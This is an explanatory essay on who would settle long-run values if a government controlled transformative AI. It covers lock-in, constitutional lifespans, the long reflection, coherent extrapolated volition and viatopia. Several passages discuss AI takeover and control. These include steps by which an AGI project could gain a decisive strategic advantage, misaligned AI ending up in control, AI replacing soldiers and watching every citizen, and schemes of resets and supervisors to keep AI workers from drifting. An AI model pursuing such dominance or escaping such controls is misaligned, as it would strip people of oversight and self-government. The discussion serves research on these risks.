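# Who decides long-term values if a government controls transformative AI

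## What would a government that controlled transformative AI be deciding?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If a nation, or several nations acting together, came to control it, their decisions might go far beyond ordinary policy and fix a civilisation's long-run values, meaning the goals and moral principles that guide how it uses its resources over very long periods. A government might make these decisions carefully or in haste, and few people have written about which is more likely. The direct evidence is almost all argument about a situation that has not yet arisen, and the rest is analogy with older technologies and institutions.

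Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The word has recently become ambiguous in the United States because President Trump uses it to mean AI in general. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, distinguishes his usage from the older meaning. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of one in late 2026, when he said that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability.

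Government control here means a state's power to decide how developers build the most capable AI, what goals the AI pursues and who may use it, whether or not the state owns it.

### Forms of government control

Regulation, the lightest form of control, lets companies keep their systems while the state sets limits on them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a "light-touch" version that they think resembles present practice. They doubt it can last because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. Light regulation also meets only part of the definition above, since a government may forbid certain uses and still leave a company to choose what its system aims at.

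A government can go further through contracts and compulsion without changing who builds the AI. It is a large customer and can attach conditions to what it buys. It can also become a part-owner. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported this possibility for the United States in June 2026. A minority stake does not by itself determine what a system aims at, however, and a government can give orders without owning any shares and back them with force. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) points out that a government starts with far more hard power than any company, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take it over or threaten to.

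In a national project, the state itself leads AI development. Barnett and Scher describe an American version in which the government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. For this to go well, the project would need to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep its own systems under control, turn its technical lead into a decisive one and prevent a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in as high under such a project. Lock-in means that certain values or institutions persist for a very long time and are very hard to change. They rate the risk as middling under the other three scenarios they consider, one of which is a worldwide halt. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt and are not based on measurement.

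*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines a multinational project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Under its proposal, the project would still hire one or more companies to do the technical work, so the forms of control overlap in practice. The project would limit any one country's power more tightly than a purely American project, but would be more bureaucratic. It would be more feasible than a project under the United Nations and less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council, but less legitimate and less likely to include China.

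The precedent for the proposal is Intelsat, which set up and managed the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states governed it with votes weighted by their use of the system, and COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established, managed it for the first 15 years. By analogy, this supports the claim that states can jointly run a technology of commercial and strategic importance. It is little evidence of how they would deliberate about values, because a satellite network doesn't need a moral code.

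### How an AGI project could become a world government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, January 2026) is the fullest statement of why control of AI might amount to control of the future. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers can align AGI, that is, make it pursue the goals they choose for it.
2. The first project to build AGI must then choose those goals. It needs a model specification, the written document that says how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it follows (some developers call it a constitution).
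3. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, both where the document is unclear and when someone proposes to change it.
4. So the board by default controls how the project's AGI behaves, and how the later systems that the project builds behave.
5. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence.
6. Unless other actors check it soon, the project then gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival.
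7. At that point the project determines what happens next for the world, and is a world government in fact if not in name.

The early steps of the argument concern authority inside the project and don't require a dramatic assumption about speed. Any written document has gaps, and somebody must fill them. The board is the obvious choice, but the argument is also consistent with a legislature or a court having the final say.

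The later steps of the argument are speculative, as its authors acknowledge. They imagine a project that could automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop anyone else from building superintelligence and take control of resources in space. How plausible this is depends on the speed of AI progress, its scale (how long rapid progress continues, and so how capable the resulting systems become) and its concentration. The less the project depends on outsiders, the more concentrated progress is. If it must keep buying chips or machinery from firms abroad, those firms and their governments keep some leverage over it.

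MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They infer that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. But these growth figures describe inputs to research, and it is less certain how far more inputs would lead to more discoveries, particularly in fields where experiments are slow or expensive.

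The same paper gives a toy example of how a small lead could become a very large one. Suppose an economy grows as E(t) = e^(t^n), with n greater than 1 so that growth keeps accelerating, and the leader is c units of time further along the same curve. The ratio between the two economies is then e^((t+c)^n − t^n), which rises with t. For n = 2 and c = 1, the leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth (n = 1), the ratio would stay at about 2.7. Nobody knows whether growth will accelerate in this way, but if it does, a head start can turn into dominance without any fighting.

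The argument can fail at several points. Alignment may prove too hard, leaving the AI in control instead of the board. Bottlenecks may hold progress back until competitors catch up. Foreign governments may threaten war, or withhold components essential to chipmakers, until the project shares its model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained system. Barnett and Scher describe a related situation in which the threat of sabotage keeps AI development slow in every country. They question its stability because rivals must be able to see into one another's projects and interfere with them. A project might also give its power away, for example by publishing the weights. MacAskill and Hadshar think the argument still applies in that case, since the project would still have made the choice.

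MacAskill and Hadshar call an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they claim only that a very fast, very sustained and very concentrated one can't be ruled out. They also describe their note as closer to work in progress than to finished research. Their claims therefore don't justify treating a world government as the expected result of the first AGI project. Even without a decisive advantage, a government that chose the specification for the AI in its own ministries, army and economy would be settling values for at least its own population.

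MacAskill and Hadshar expect that if a private company gets to AGI first, its government will intervene anyway and set up a project in a hurry, without partners. A government might therefore acquire this authority before it has thought about how to use it. They also concede in a footnote that pushing for government leadership could concentrate power further, because governments face fewer checks than companies do. A forum commenter, damc4, raised the same worry in reply to their note, arguing that elected governments have worked tolerably well, but never when officials had the chance to seize so much power so quickly. The commenter also asked who specifically would decide the AI's goal.

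### Where the values would enter

Among other things, the government would have to specify whom the AI obeys, which could be a head of government, a board, a legislature, or a written text that overrides them all. This choice matters more than choosing a loyal civil servant. Dictators today need supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that AI which follows one leader's commands could replace them in the army and the bureaucracy. Forethought's draft treaty for a multinational project would therefore limit the specification so that the AI could not be loyal to any single country or person.

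The power to amend the specification is closely tied to this. Under the draft treaty, limits on the specification count as a major decision and need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52%, so it could block any change to those limits but not make one alone. It could decide lesser matters by itself. How much it could change alone therefore depends largely on which parts of the specification count as fundamental. The two-thirds rule also protects whatever text the project adopts first. Forethought would soften this by making the treaty interim, with definitive terms replacing it within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If it is unclear whether AGI has arrived, a committee of experts would decide, and its decision would in effect start the five-year period.

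The government might also be deciding how to allocate resources beyond Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an intelligence explosion would make this decision arise sooner. They estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's energy output. They also think a settled star system would probably be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever arrives first would keep what it takes indefinitely. They compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory some fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws power from that land today. The physics of attack and defence between stars is conjecture, but a government with a large enough lead could decide alone who may legally claim what.

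Perhaps the hardest of these decisions is what standing to give digital minds. Nobody knows what would make an AI system conscious, so a society could create vast numbers of them without agreeing on whether they can suffer. A government would have to decide whether they should be protected from harm and whether they may own property, refuse work, or vote. A rule of one vote per copy would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Denying AI systems rights because they say they aren't sentient would also be risky, since the companies that own them have a commercial reason to train them to say so, whether or not it is true.

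A government can settle each of these questions by doing nothing. If the specification has no rule for amendment, the board amends it. Without an agreement on space, the first to arrive takes what it can hold. Without a law on digital minds, whoever runs them owns them. An official who could change one of these defaults but doesn't has made a choice, even if the subject never appears on an agenda. Time pressure makes such choices more common. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare rapid technological change to a century of normal change in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials with so little time would decide very few questions and leave the rest to defaults.

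A government with superintelligent advisers could ask them what to do. Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, thought this might turn out well but advised against counting on it. He imagined that the first transformative AI was a copy of a human mind, which could multiply into a collectively superintelligent group. Few people would hand the future over to that group merely because it was clever. The government would also have to decide whom the advisers obey before they could give any advice, and that decision may affect the advice.

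### Karnofsky's question

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, came closest to asking directly how a government would behave in this position. His research questions included what history, policy and culture show about how competent different governments are, how likely they are to understand and reduce catastrophic risks, and how likely each would be to host an effective long reflection if it became dominant. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity is safe and debates its values before taking irreversible steps, though people disagree about whether it is feasible or even desirable. Karnofsky's list of possible long-run outcomes included very large but mediocre worlds, which might arise, for example, under a world government whose leaders never did much reflecting.

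Karnofsky's colleagues Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith led a team that built a rough spreadsheet estimating each country's chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI, how various interventions would change that chance, and how likely different outcomes were once a given country had the lead. The team then varied the assumptions to find which conclusions held up under many of them and which assumptions mattered enough to study further. Karnofsky called the spreadsheet hard to follow and probably brittle, since small modelling choices might change the answer a great deal, and said that anyone who relied on it for a serious decision would deserve mockery.

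A simple case with two countries shows how brittle the argument for helping one of them is. Let p be the chance that country A gains the lead rather than country B, and let a and b be the chances that A and B would host an effective long reflection if they led. The overall chance of one is pa + (1 − p)b, so raising p changes the total by (a − b) times the increase. If a is 30% and b is 10%, raising p by ten points raises the total by two points. If a is 10% and b is 15%, the same increase lowers the total by half a point. These figures are only illustrative, but whether helping A does good depends on whether a is greater than b, and nobody has measured either. Karnofsky thought that confidence on questions like these could justify spending billions of dollars.

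His phrase about hosting an effective long reflection also combines three questions that need separate answers: who holds the authority, how carefully they use it, and whether anyone can reverse the result. The first depends on law and force, meaning whose approval changes the specification and who could stop them. The form of government does not settle the second. A coalition of democracies could spread authority widely and still approve a specification in a week, and a single ruler could in principle consult for years. Nor does the care taken over a decision determine whether it can be reversed. A government may deliberate carefully and then make a permanent mistake, while a hasty rule may do little damage if it lapses before much depends on it. The expiry date in Forethought's draft treaty addresses only reversal. It would let a later board choose again but would not make the first board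 more careful.

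## Could a hasty choice be undone later?

Governments often decide in a hurry, and later governments repeal much of what they did. Suppose a rushed choice of values leaves society worse off by a fixed amount each year, compared with the choice that careful thought would have produced. The total loss is that amount multiplied by the number of years the choice stays in force. If a successor replaces it after 20 years, careful thought would have prevented 20 years of loss. If nobody ever replaces it, almost any safe delay would have been worthwhile. Haste therefore matters most if AI makes political choices last much longer than they have so far.

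*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that a hasty choice could become impossible to undo. It claims that AGI would make it technically feasible to keep a chosen set of values in force for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It says much less about how likely anyone is to do this. No AGI-based institution for preserving values exists, so the evidence is engineering reasoning and analogies to past states.

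The paper counts a feature of society as locked in when its long-run form was notably uncertain before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards. It acknowledges that this definition covers two very different cases. In the first, a rash decision fixes one person's current best guess. In the second, a thoughtful society remains open to argument but has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind. The worry about haste applies only to the first case.

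### How AI could keep values in force

Writing preserves little of what its writers thought, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI system could preserve far more. It could discuss difficult cases at length with a government's founders, then judge new cases as they would have. If engineers learn to emulate human brains in software, a government could even preserve the founders' own minds.

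Keeping several digital copies also makes it possible to correct errors. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about once in 3,400 times, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. Copies on several continents would protect against earthquakes and fires. But voting corrects only independent errors. If the founders made a mistake, every copy contains it, and the system preserves it along with everything else.

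To act on its stored values, a government could use AI systems built to share its goals instead of human staff, who have their own ambitions. Those systems might still change as they learn, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The government could regularly reset its AI workers to a tested state. It could have supervisors who had seen less of the troubling material check those who had seen more. It could also start up the original, unaltered AI to judge any new or important question. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares this last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

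*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) argues that a constitution restrains a leader only when citizens or elites expect one another to resist a violation. If the others stay quiet, each of them is safer staying quiet too. An AI that controlled the army and followed the constitution would not need others to resist with it, so a leader could no longer count on people being afraid to act first.

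The last part of the argument concerns the things that brought down earlier governments:

- **Outside powers.** Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreign examples can also weaken a regime: the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no neighbours to invade it or to be compared with.
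- **Death.** Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems need not age. However, Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, so this cause may matter less than it seems.
- **New technology.** Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would stop once there was nothing important left to invent, or earlier if one group were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.
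- **Disloyalty and revolt.** Once loyal AI had replaced soldiers and officials, nobody inside the state could join a coup or stand aside for one, and a popular uprising would face overwhelming force.

To prevent revolt, a government could, at the extreme, assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. For eight billion people, that is about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output at the time. But they note that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year. They also doubt that a dominant government would need to watch everyone so closely.

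### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that developers can align AI, though Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of alignment. The systems need only be about as capable as humans, and a government without competitors could use slow and expensive methods to check them. If alignment failed and AI took control, the result might be just as hard to undo, but the values that lasted would not be the government's.

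They are confident in the claims about storage and about holding off rivals, but less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. This uncertainty is serious over a million years, because even a very rare failure would have time to occur.

The argument also depends on the absence of serious rivals. Its strongest claim applies to an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, or one that most of the world's major powers have agreed to set up and arm. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength or escaping into space to start again. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about computer security, since a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

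### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are a useful comparison because their drafters usually want them to last. Elkins and colleagues counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They estimate that these last 17 years on average, that half end by age 18, and that 19% reach age 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), gives a median lifespan of 19 years. Its introduction recounts that Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years, a figure he took from actuarial tables.

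If the chance of replacement is p each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, and the average life is about 1/p years. An average life of 19 or 20 years implies a p of about 5%. At that rate, 8% of constitutions reach 50 years and 0.6% reach a century. If p is one in a million, the chance of surviving is 99.9% over a thousand years and 37% over a million.

Assuming a constant p is a simplification that predicts too few old constitutions. Elkins and colleagues estimate that 19% reach age 50. Part of the discrepancy comes from treating nineteen years as the mean lifespan. If it is the median, p is about 3.6% and the predicted share reaching 50 is 16%. The risk also changes with age, peaking at around 10 and 35 years, and varies a great deal by region, with a mean lifespan of 12.4 years in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. Using a different method, Brian Christopher Jones,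 a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, found a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada.

A rate of one in a million is about 50,000 times lower than 5%, but it can be derived from an estimate of natural risk. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of ending humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers, which is roughly one in a million per year. If AI removed every political cause of failure, and the resulting institution were as vulnerable to nature as humanity is, that rate would be about right. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would be less vulnerable, because machines could run on nuclear power through years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

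Removing every political cause of failure would be difficult. Small yearly risks roughly add up, so suppose that the 5% consists of five causes at 1% each. If AI eliminates four of them, p is still 1%, the average lock-in lasts a century, and the chance of one lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. A lock-in of a million years therefore requires almost every cause of failure to disappear. This is a good reason to doubt the longest estimates, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a bad choice could last a few centuries, because AI would have to remove only some of the causes.

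### Choices that only tilt what follows

MacAskill's Forethought essay shows how a government might last a very long time even if it lacks the means to do so at the start. Suppose a world government's leaders are fairly sure of holding power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a government can hold power permanently depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the chance of losing power halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. If it stays at 10% per period, they will eventually lose power, but they still have a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years. These numbers are invented, but they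 show that the first government could keep power without a perfect system if it kept improving its hold faster than new threats arose.

MacAskill also considers events that change the odds of different futures without settling the outcome. A world dictator might later give up power or think hard about what is right, so a dictatorship doesn't guarantee any particular future, but it does make some much more likely than others. The same is true of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence. Either country's system of government might change greatly afterwards, but its original form could influence what it became.

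Some of MacAskill's cases don't involve a dominant power. If defence becomes much easier than attack, several countries could keep their territory and different values indefinitely. A generation that can choose the preferences of its AI systems, and perhaps of its children, might pass on its moral views almost unchanged. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works in a similar way, choosing the next generation's preferences could stop it, even in a democracy.

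He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. If the future could only be good or bad, with even odds, a shift to about 79 to 21 in either direction would reduce the variance by that much. The estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model. On this view, a hasty government could do permanent damage by making a good future less likely, even if later governments remained free to choose differently.

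### Slow progress, reinterpretation and restraint

AI progress might be slow, or many countries might share it, in which case no government would have the dominance the argument requires. Finnveden and colleagues reply that their case needs neither superintelligence nor a sudden breakthrough, and that an institution could become more stable over time. A country could also lock in values within its own borders.

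Rival countries might even bind one another by treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "treaty bots" that would enforce an agreement, potentially after both sides had come to regret it. But each side would need to verify what the other's military AI was built to obey, and MacAskill expects that to depend on advances in reading the inner workings of AI systems. So shared progress makes a hasty choice easier to correct as long as rivals remain independent and cannot yet reliably bind themselves this way. Slow progress also helps, because it gives opponents time to organise before a choice can be entrenched.

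Reinterpretation could also undo a hasty choice. The US Constitution has survived partly because judges keep fitting it to modern life. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching 50 years, against 13% for one that is fairly hard to amend. The constitutions that last may therefore be the ones that are easier to adapt. How long a constitution lasts is also a poor measure of how long a political system lasts. Colombia changed regime several times under one constitution, while the Dominican Republic wrote 29 and, according to Elkins and colleagues, stayed authoritarian throughout.

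Finnveden and colleagues describe an AI government that would put an unclear case to many copies of the original judge, giving each a different summary and presenting the arguments in a different order. Persistent disagreement would be a warning that values had drifted. If a particular argument repeatedly caused problems, the government could choose a safe option and avoid that argument in future. In the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological development altogether.

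These measures might prevent reinterpretation, but they would give a good deal of power to whoever wrote the summaries. More importantly, a government that suppresses troublesome arguments loses its best way of discovering that its original choice was a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that institutions which keep doing philosophy might all converge on similar behaviour. If so, a government could recover from a hasty choice as long as it kept thinking and remained willing to act on what it learned.

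A government might also choose not to bind itself. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could never change. But they point out that small chances add up. If a society has a 1% chance each year of entering a permanent state, the chance that it has done so is 63% after one century and over 99% after five. The yearly chance could instead fall over time, as people learned to avoid such states. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society where lock-in always remains unlikely has already made at least one of its features stable.

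Some lock-in could happen even if few governments wanted it to be total. Many people would like permanent basic rights, or a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill adds that leaving the future open can look reckless, since a democrat who does so risks a fascist government later.

Emergency measures might also end up binding later governments. If AI compresses decades of upheaval into a few years, officials will want surveillance and strong enforcement just to get through those years safely. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that once these are in place, making them last much longer could take few extra resources. A government could then bind its successors without ever having decided to. Even an expiry date would help only if those in power when it arrived still had some reason to obey it.

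## What would careful deliberation about long-run values look like?

The best-known proposal for deliberating carefully about long-run values is the long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three phases. Humanity would first reach "existential security", then work out what kind of future would be best, and only then act on the answer. Nobody has tried anything like this, so the arguments for and against it are philosophical.

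### Safety first, then debate

Existential security is a state in which the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its prospects is low and stays low. *What is existential security?*, a forum post that collects passages from Ord's book, notes that the risk must stay low because small yearly risks add up. Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, or about 0.18% a year. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 80 million. For a 90% chance of surviving that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 170 times lower.

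Some advocates have periods of that length in mind. Ord suggests centuries or more. William MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years in 2018, and in another interview imagined 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. He favors long deliberation because confident, intelligent people have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle was deeply committed to ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making mistakes that their descendants will find just as obvious.

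MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* also describes a "morally exploratory world", in which people choose freely among different societies and the best ones win out over time. People would test moral ideas by living under them as well as by arguing about them. Someone would still have to stop any society from conquering the others or preventing its members from leaving.

Neither philosopher settles who takes part in the decision. Ord asks what all humans would do if they were sufficiently coordinated, so he doesn't address who decides when they aren't. MacAskill's 10 billion debaters include everyone, but he gives no rule for turning their debate into a decision.

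Enforcement is also unsettled. Ord, as quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), wants institutions that can act decisively against global risks, but worries that a world government could turn totalitarian or lock in bad values. He guesses that the world needs only a "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), leaves open how to implement the idea. A government that controlled transformative AI could settle both enforcement and implementation by default. A government strong enough to enforce the long reflection could probably also decide who was heard during it and when it ended.

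### Could anyone sustain a long pause?

Hanson thinks Ord's minimal rules would fall far short of preventing irreversible change. People's everyday choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would mean controlling much of ordinary life, which would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics.

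He also thinks the pause itself would entrench certain values. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if 20 blocs of countries must all consent, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all agree is only 12%.

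Ord asks only for confidence before bold and potentially irreversible actions, such as redesigning human biology. Hanson replies that ordinary change is irreversible too. That is true, but a culture that has drifted for a century can still change in new ways, even if it can't go back. Lock-in removes that freedom, and a pause aimed only at lock-in would restrict much less than a pause on all irreversible change. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. A government could do this by postponing the permanent clauses of a model specification, or claims on other star systems, while leaving most of life alone.

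A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* says Hanson opposes the idea because he has different values and doesn't especially want the future to be good by present human standards. Even if that explains his motive, his point about enforcement still needs an answer.

Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that the phases come in an impossible order. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but choosing a world political order is the kind of decision the reflection is supposed to inform. The same is true of enhancing people's intelligence so that they can reflect better, or extending their lives so that they live to see the reflection end. EA Forum's *Long reflection* argues more generally that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict throughout, so it may be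 a mistake to divide the future into two clean stages. A defender could give up the two stages and treat each safety measure as provisional, to be reconsidered after more thought. But some measures, such as disarming every other country, would be hard to undo.

Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would give up benefits for the sake of distant descendants. Some group would gain by breaking the pause, and the more people expected this, the less reason anyone would have to keep to it. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could maintain the pause. He also asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it did manage to run a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years.

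He thinks the best reply is that the reflection might not take long. He cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10^36 mental computations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second. Such a computer could match that human total in a millionth of a second. Stocker objects that people would have to build the computer first, and could make irreversible mistakes while doing so.

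MacAskill has since moved towards the shorter version. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he says superintelligence might allow so much thinking in a short time that reflection need not take long. This weakens the objections about enforcement, since a government could maintain a two-year pause far more easily than a 10,000-year one.

However, speed helps only if more thinking produces better values. Stocker suspects that good philosophy depends on the pressures of a particular time and place, so a society devoted to reflection might do it badly, or end up defending whatever had made the reflection possible. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people lack a workable moral theory, are bad at long-range strategy and overestimate their competence at both. Correcting these flaws could take a long time and might not succeed, so a government could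 wait for decades without becoming any wiser.

### Asking an AI what people would want

Another approach leaves most of the deliberation to an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and "extrapolation" for working that out.

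Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence deliberate on everyone's behalf. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. A firm preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a confused one held by 60%, so this would not be a majority vote.

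The AI would need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. The harder a conclusion was to explain to people as they are now, the less weight the AI would give it, particularly if it was a command to act. If the AI couldn't work out what humanity wanted, it would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

Rivals might accept the procedure before they know the result, which is part of its appeal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. The same page describes a hypothetical case in which the ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligence. If they had told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle, they would have bound their descendants to a value those descendants rejected. A good procedure would have let the goal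 improve as people learned more.

Yudkowsky's proposal still requires human judgement, because somebody must decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person, and how to combine conflicting wishes. Arbital describes the task as far too difficult for a first advanced AI and says that system should do something simpler. Whoever controlled the first system would have to hold power safely, and then keep a promise to build a second one to carry out the proposal.

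An error in the method for combining wishes could also be disastrous. Thomas Cederborg found one in a bargaining procedure suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this procedure, each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. He wrote that anyone who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to carry out the plan, and that the plan probably wasn't a good move for unenhanced humans in any case.

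In his original paper, he also argued that one shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. A government could make the same claim by announcing that its AI had calculated what citizens would want after reflection, and the citizens might have no way to check. In an ordinary debate, they can at least hear the arguments and reject them.

### Viatopia

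MacAskill now prefers a broader aim, of which the long reflection is one possible version. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a society that has not reached its final form but is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He rejects utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, because past utopias look appalling now. He thinks "protopianism", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time, gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once, for instance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

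In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing of value would qualify, because its expected value is 60 and the threshold is 50. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real society, so a government would have to rely on MacAskill's provisional list of conditions, which includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, letting better arguments win over time, and making these arrangements hard to overturn.

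The last condition is somewhat in tension with keeping options open, because anything hard to overturn closes some options. MacAskill responds with an analogy to the US Constitutional Convention in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. A society could fix a process of deliberation that allows experiments without fixing the result. The distinction is sensible, although a process also favours some results over others. One reader of his essay doubted that humanity could reach a useful consensus and called the hope for one a form of utopianism.

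### Would people come to agree?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people who reflected under good conditions would reach the correct moral view and act on it. If they would, it might hardly matter who held power, since even a dictator would eventually see what was best. A surprising number of people who read early drafts believed this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely.

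They argue that much present agreement is about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once technology can supply these in abundance, people will have to choose between competing final goals. One person might want lives of pure bliss, and another might want lives in which people get what they want. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after the US federal government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice.

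People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move much further apart as they do more. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two walkers who start together are still close after each goes 10 metres in any direction, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. In a purely random walk, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times as much reflection would leave people's views 10 times as far apart. This comparison would be misleading if good arguments steadily moved everyone's views in the same direction.

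Whether people would come to agree through deliberation depends partly on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, people may find them, but the truth might seem so strange that they refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are none, nothing outside people's own starting points would lead them to agree. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them.

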